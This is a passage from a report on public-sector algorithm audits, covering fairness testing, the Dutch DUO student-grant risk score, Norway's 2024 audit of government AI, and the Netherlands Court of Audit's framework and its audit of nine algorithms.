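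None of this establishes how large a gap is too large. Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide for Europe's equality bodies, lists ambiguous thresholds and the match between fairness measures and the law among its open challenges. Statisticians sometimes set a tolerance, such as the 0.05 that Pfisterer uses as an example in a guide to fairness-testing software. This convention has no legal force and is hard to apply to small samples. If the model were equally good at finding fraud in both groups, with 200 frauds in group A and 100 in B, the shares caught would still differ by five percentage points or more about three times in ten by chance.

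The fraud rates also need checking. If investigators had examined only suspicious claims, and had been quicker to suspect people in group A, the recorded difference between the groups could be partly a result of how they chose claims. Every measure in the table except the selection rate would then be unreliable.

### Removing the sensitive attribute: the Dutch student grants

Riksrevisjonen considers it insufficient for an agency to defend its model by saying that group membership isn't an input, because other inputs can act as proxies for it. Riksrevisjonen calls this approach "fairness through unawareness". Leaving out the sensitive attribute also undermines one of the usual tests. To check for counterfactual fairness, an auditor changes only that attribute in a person's file and sees whether the result changes. If the attribute isn't an input, changing it can't affect the result, however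 unequal the outcomes are.

From 2012 to 2023, for example, the Dutch education agency DUO used a risk score to help decide which students to investigate for wrongly claiming the grant for living away from their parents. People wrote the scoring rule by hand, without machine learning, but an auditor would measure its fairness in the same way.

The score depended mainly on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address, and didn't include origin. A 21-year-old living three kilometres from home normally got 65 points, which DUO multiplied by 1.2 for students at the lowest levels of vocational education and by 0.8 for university students. The vocational student therefore scored 78 and counted as "high risk", while the university student scored 52 and did not.

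Holstege and colleagues tested this score on data for 248,649 students from 2014. They left out 34,050 whose risk was unknown, for instance because DUO did not know how far away their parents lived. They used a clustering program to sort the rest by the three characteristics and find groups with unusual shares of high-risk students. They formed the clusters with 80% of the data and used the other 20% to test whether the differences were real.

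| Cluster, 2014 | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: university students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| 2: mainly higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| 3: more vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The differences between clusters persisted in the data the researchers had held back. In the smaller 2019 population, the program found two clusters. In one, 17% of students were rated high risk and the estimated non-European share was 14%. In the other, the figures were 46% and 36%.

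Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, gave the researchers rounded totals for each combination of education, age and distance, rather than any individual's origin. The researchers used these totals to estimate the share in each cluster. If origin made no further difference within a cluster, the 2014 figures imply that DUO rated roughly 28% of students with a non-European background as high risk, compared with 18% of the others.

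The study uses demographic parity as its measure because indirect discrimination concerns the effect on groups. Few other measures were possible, since DUO had manually reviewed only 3,179 students and the true outcome for everyone else was unknown. The study therefore can't show whether honest students of non-European origin were more likely than other honest students to face an investigation.

The tool was almost bound to find clusters with very different scores, because it sorted students by the same three characteristics that DUO used to calculate the score. The important result, the link to migration background, came from the official statistics rather than the clustering. Holstege and colleagues present the tool as a starting point for human experts and accept that it can't establish unlawful discrimination alone. In this case the government had already concluded that there was indirect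 discrimination. In 2024 the education minister apologised for it and announced €61 million in compensation.

### Security, changes and drift

Riksrevisjonen's questions about access rights, logs and backups would suit almost any government computer system. For the fraud model, an auditor could compare the list of administrators with the current staff list and check whether anyone who has left can still change the threshold.

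Machine learning adds some risks, such as poisoning, in which an attacker plants false examples in the training data. Riksrevisjonen found no such new risks in the systems it examined, but some people have a motive to evade a fraud model. A claimant who learns that three changes of address trigger a check can stop reporting moves. Riksrevisjonen also asks how a system responds to faulty or manipulated data. An auditor with access to the model can test this by blanking out the income field in 100 claims. Schwarz similarly tested the sepsis model's robustness by making minor changes to its input data.

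To check change control, the auditor can pick the latest update and ask who assessed its consequences and who approved it. The auditor can also run the 2,000 test claims through the old and new versions, which may reveal something the agency missed. Suppose the new version finds 246 frauds instead of 240, but flags 126 honest people in group B instead of 90. The agency could accurately report that the update finds more fraud, but the false positive rate in group B would have risen from 10% to 14%.

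Drift can be harder to notice. Suppose a new benefit rule changes how people fill in their claims, and a year later the model catches only 60% of the frauds and wrongly flags 15% of honest people. If the fraud rates stay the same, it still flags 240 of every 1,000 people in group A, but now 120 are frauds and 120 are honest. An agency that monitors only the number of flags in that group would see no change, although precision has fallen from 67% to 50%. Accuracy across both groups has dropped to about 81%, which is lower than it would be if the model flagged nobody.

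The agency could notice the fall in precision from its investigations, but not the frauds the model misses, because nobody investigates unflagged claims. It also needs to check a random sample of those claims. In a sample of 200, investigators would expect to find about 8 frauds before the drift and 15 after it. A single sample could be misleading, so the auditor should ask for several months of these checks, broken down by group, and find out who has the authority to switch the model off if the results get worse.

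## Which audits used the white paper and what it changed

The white paper's influence on an audit is clearest when the auditors used its questions or tests. A citation in guidance is weaker evidence, because it shows only that someone thought the white paper worth reading. An AI audit by an SAI after 2020 is not in itself evidence of influence. By this standard, the best-documented case is Norway's 2024 audit of AI in central government, for which Riksrevisjonen drew up its list of questions.

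### How Norway used it

The audit covered 2018 to 2023. The auditors wanted to know whether government bodies used AI to improve their services, whether they followed ethical principles, and whether the digitalisation ministry's coordination encouraged responsible use. They wrote to 214 agencies, hospital trusts and state-owned companies, and 194 replied. They then surveyed the people responsible for particular systems, which gave them details of 189 systems out of about 300. They used the white paper only when they examined four systems in depth.

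Riksrevisjonen's *Kunstig intelligens* (2024) ("Artificial intelligence"), the full report in Norwegian, explains how the auditors chose the four systems. They gave each system in the survey a risk score, which was higher if the system used personal data, had a complex algorithm or relied on outside consultants. They then looked for variety, including at least one system used in health and one bought from a supplier. They met the teams behind eight candidates and dropped four, some because the model was so simple that it barely counted as AI, and others because the agency had bought a system that needed no adaptation.

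Riksrevisjonen's auditors based their questions on the white paper and the Dutch audit framework, and grouped them under governance, privacy, equal treatment, transparency, and robustness and security. They kept only questions they could answer from documents and interviews, which excluded any that required, for example, a review of the program code. Riksrevisjonen acknowledges that the auditors could therefore establish whether an agency had procedures and a documented process, but not whether its system actually violated any of the principles.

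Norway's audit office ran no technical tests on these systems, even though it helped write the white paper and has its own data scientists. This is a big omission, because retraining a model or recalculating its error rates for each group is much of what the white paper adds to an ordinary IT audit. The audit is good evidence that the white paper's questions are usable, but it provides no evidence about the tests.

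### The scores and what they hide

The auditors rated each question low, medium or high, a simplified version of the six-level scale in COBIT, a widely used framework for managing IT. They counted these ratings as 0, 0.5 and 1 and averaged them under each heading. Suppose the benefits agency from the earlier examples gets three high, three medium and two low ratings for transparency:

(3 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 8 = 4.5 / 8 = 56%

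A second agency with four high ratings, one medium and three low also scores 56%. It does better than the first on half the questions but has almost completely neglected three others, which the percentage doesn't show.

The average also gives every question equal weight. Riksrevisjonen's list has six questions on equal treatment, one of which applies only to bought or outsourced systems. The other five cover fairness in the design, bias in the data source, how representative the data are, safeguards in the modelling choices, and whether the data and model lead to discrimination. If an agency built its own model and got a low rating on discrimination but high ratings on the other four, it would score 80%. A single rating can move the score by 20 percentage points, so small differences between systems mean little.

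Riksrevisjonen calls the result an "activity level" because not every requirement is equally relevant to every system, and a low or medium rating may sometimes be enough. That is sensible, but it makes the percentage harder to use, because a score of 56% could mean that the agency skipped either irrelevant or essential work. The auditors also published only the lowest and highest scores among the three systems that agencies had built themselves, so readers can't see which agency did worst. It would have been more useful to publish the individual ratings, with a sentence on whether each low one mattered.

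### What the auditors found in the four systems

The three self-built systems scored high on governance, privacy, and robustness and security. Their scores for transparency and equal treatment were lower and varied more. The auditors left the hospital's system out of this comparison because it is part of a certified microscope. The body that certified the microscope, not the hospital, is responsible for checking some of the requirements.

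| Agency | What the system does | Approach to equal treatment | Explanation of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax Administration | Selects tax deductions to check | Compares performance across types of deduction, but not groups of people | Calculates SHAP values |
| Labour Inspection Authority | Selects businesses to inspect | Uses the model only within groups of similar businesses | Began with a simple model, then added SHAP values for a more complex one in 2023 |
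| Public Service Pension Fund | Selects pension payments to recheck | Leaves out name, age, sex and marital status | Uses a partly explainable type of model, but has not documented how well it can be explained |
| St. Olavs Hospital | Classifies cells for cancer diagnosis | Compares accuracy across organs and cancer types, but not groups of people | None, and the hospital does not know the type of algorithm |

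The systems seem to be useful. The tax model has been in use since 2014, and a larger share of the deductions it flags now turns out to be wrong. Checks also uncover more money on average. But of the three agencies that built their own systems, only the Tax Administration had evaluated its system systematically. None of the three had set quality and performance targets for deciding when the model was good enough to use. The agencies had assessed the risks of their cloud platforms and of handling personal data in general, but not the risks of the algorithms themselves. They often did not document why they had chosen one model over another.

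On equal treatment, the agencies argued that everyone goes through the same calculation and that a person always makes the final decision. Neither argument is convincing, because the same calculation can be less accurate for one group than for another, and Riksrevisjonen points out that a system can discriminate even if it only supports a human decision. A caseworker who sees only the selected files would not notice that the model had passed over similar people in another group.

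The Labour Inspection Authority's more specific defence is that its selection can't be skewed even if the model is, because the authority first decides which kinds of business to inspect and the model then chooses among similar ones. This keeps the model from comparing restaurants with building firms, but it could still keep choosing one kind of restaurant owner for no good reason.

The hospital's case shows how little a buyer may know about the software it buys. Its tender listed "transparency" as a wish, but nobody followed this up during purchase or validation. The hospital therefore had no information about the training data and no way to explain the results. It said this was because AI made up only a small part of the equipment. Laboratory staff and a pathologist do verify the results, and the analysis is only one of several inputs to a diagnosis.

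The survey suggests that these four agencies are not unusual. About 16% of the systems it covered could directly and substantially affect individuals. Respondents had tested only 13% of those for bias, or about four out of 30. They had not tested 58%, and did not know whether the other 29% had been tested. Some said they lacked the data for a test, or that the law did not allow them to use the necessary personal data. The auditors also collected risk-assessment guidelines from 21 bodies and found that none mentioned the danger of a trained model leaking personal data.

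### The wider conclusions and the minister's response

Fewer than half of the roughly 200 bodies had any experience with AI, and over half of the systems in the survey used only simple models. Unclear law, poor access to good data and a shortage of skills held agencies back. Riksrevisjonen judged it "unsatisfactory", the mildest of its three levels of criticism, that the digitalisation ministry had not done more to help. It recommended that the ministry improve shared infrastructure, help clarify the law and give practical guidance on ethical principles.

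The English version of the report includes a correction from October 2025. According to Riksrevisjonen, it concerns only a footnote about an estimate that AI could make public work equivalent to 155,000 full-time jobs more efficient. The new footnote explains that the consultancy behind the figure used GPT-4, a language model, to estimate how much AI could be used in different kinds of job, and it describes the uncertainty of this method. The findings on the four systems did not change.

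Karianne Tung, the digitalisation minister, agreed in her August 2024 reply that the public sector had to make better use of AI. She said the government had set up her ministry that year because it had already seen many of the same weaknesses. She promised a new digitalisation strategy, national infrastructure for AI and better guidance, and mentioned a billion kroner for research over five years. She also repeated her target that 80% of the public sector should use AI by 2025. She did not commit in the letter to making agencies test for bias.

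The whole scrutiny committee of Norway's parliament, Stortinget, also backed the auditors' conclusions, level of criticism and recommendations in its report of 19 November 2024, *Riksrevisjonens undersøkelse av bruk av kunstig intelligens i staten*. Members from two left-wing parties added that they were worried by how unevenly agencies followed the ethical principles.

The white paper contributed only a small part of this. The criticism of the ministry rests mostly on the surveys and interviews, and all the formal recommendations were for the ministry rather than the four agencies. The white paper helped the auditors ask detailed questions about equal treatment and transparency, and so discover how little the agencies had documented about either.

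### The Dutch framework and the nine algorithms

The other source of Norway's questions came from an office that had also helped write the white paper. The Netherlands Court of Audit published its audit framework in January 2021 as part of a report on algorithms in central government. Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and colleagues, in *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, describe its five parts:

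- governance and accountability
- model and data
- privacy
- general IT controls, such as access rights and backups
- ethics, which the court linked to specific risks in the other four parts

The framework's wider scope suited the Dutch government, whose algorithms were mostly simple. The court tried the framework on three algorithms, ranging from decision trees to neural networks for facial recognition, and was able to assess the risks of all three.

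The trial also exposed an obstacle to running the white paper's tests. One organisation had not stored the data its algorithm used, in order to comply with privacy law, so the auditors could not check afterwards whether the algorithm had treated people fairly. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* reports that independent auditors would like a change in the privacy law that applies to complex algorithms. A narrower solution, such as keeping a protected sample of cases for a fixed period, might be enough.

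The Netherlands Court of Audit worked on the framework and the white paper within a few months of each other. Ideas may well have passed between the two projects, but the court's account gives no grounds for calling one the source of the other. Meijer-van Leijsen and colleagues say the court drew on experts, the GDPR, existing frameworks for governance and IT controls, and the European Commission's ethics guidelines. They don't mention the white paper. The court even justified its framework by saying that nobody had yet developed specific tools for auditing algorithms, which is an odd claim from a co-author of the white paper. The timing may explain it, as the government had already responded to the court's report by 22 December 2020, so the court probably wrote much of the report before or around the time the white paper came out.

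The court then used the framework for a larger audit, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). It used a risk analysis to select nine algorithms from nine organisations. Only three met all the basic requirements. Those three decide whether drivers are medically fit, match traffic fines to number plates, and check benefit payments.

The failures differed widely in seriousness. The court says in its announcement, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), that six organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The police did not check for bias in a system that predicts where crime is likely. The National Office for Identity Data could not check for itself that a supplier's algorithm judged passport photographs correctly, and the court warned that this could lead to discrimination.

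The Dutch approach avoids one weakness of the Norwegian average, because good paperwork can't make up for a missing basic requirement. But its total of six failures includes both an agency with a poor list of users and a police force that never checked its crime forecasts for bias, so readers still need to look at the individual findings.

The audit immediately prompted the state secretary for digitisation to promise to work with the organisations on the shortcomings, but the Netherlands Court of Audit found the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". It also warned against simply switching algorithms off. The Social Insurance Bank had stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, which left staff with more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse.

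These are results of the Dutch framework, and the court does not credit the white paper with them in its account. The court's later work may not reflect the white paper's influence either. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that the court counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested, about half of them without a proper assessment of the dangers. Only 5% were in the official register of algorithms. An audit office can make such a count without the white paper's tests, which require access to a particular system.

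### Brazil, the world congress and the 2026 parallel audit

Outside the original five countries, the strongest sign of interest comes from Brazil, whose audit court surveyed government AI and then became a co-author of the white paper. This suggests that the court considers the method useful, but does not show that it has used the method to audit a system.

A presentation at INCOSAI XXV, the 25th world congress of SAIs, also brought the white paper to a wider audience, particularly offices that had never audited an algorithm. The presentation alone does not show whether any of them went on to use the method.

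Schwarz used the technical parts of the white paper more than Norway's auditors did, following its steps to rebuild the sepsis model. This was a practical application, but to a hospital model in a doctoral project, with no auditee to respond to the findings. Benítez Palma's article is closer to a commentary. He treats the white paper as an attempt to give auditors a common frame of reference, and warns that other regulators and civil society groups may take over the field if audit offices do not act.

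In a parallel audit from March 2026, twelve European SAIs, none of them among the original five, used a common set of more than 90 questions to assess how ready their countries were for AI. This kind of audit can find that a government has no strategy or that nobody is in charge, but not that a benefits agency's fraud model wrongly flags honest people more often in one group than in another. The white paper was designed for problems like the fraud model's, so the parallel audit is neither an example of its use nor evidence against it.

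### Too few specialists and the gap on generative AI

The main practical criticism is that most SAIs lack the staff for such audits. An office may have accountants and lawyers but nobody who can retrain a model, and data scientists can usually earn more elsewhere. Norway's decision to rely on documents and interviews suggests that even a well-equipped office may find full technical testing too demanding for a broad audit.

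Meijer-van Leijsen and colleagues recommend sharing the work across a mixed team, but Norway's audit shows that an office can learn a lot without examining the code. Its auditors found that performance targets were missing, choices were undocumented and a supplier's training data was unknown. An experienced performance auditor could find these problems with a good list of questions. But the auditors could not tell the Tax Administration whether its model was unfair to anyone. For a system that affects many people's income, it would be worth borrowing a specialist for a few weeks to find out.

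There may also have been too little to test. The British audit office was seeing few machine learning models in decision-making when the white paper came out, and the Dutch and Norwegian auditors found mostly simple systems. A small SAI could reasonably have decided not to hire a specialist for one or two models, though that decision becomes harder to justify as agencies adopt more AI.

Researchers have continued to propose other methods. *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms* (Brand and Hoffmann, 2025) is addressed to SAIs, as the white paper is. Researchers who proposed new frameworks that year found a gap in coverage of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). The criticism is fair because language models need different tests, but the white paper's questions about purpose, responsibility and personal data still apply.

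Norway's audit could not fill this gap because it covered tools such as ChatGPT only if an agency had adapted them or built them into its own system. It therefore left out unmodified chatbots, the quickest way for agencies to meet the minister's 80% target. Staff can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, whereas a fraud model can take years to build.
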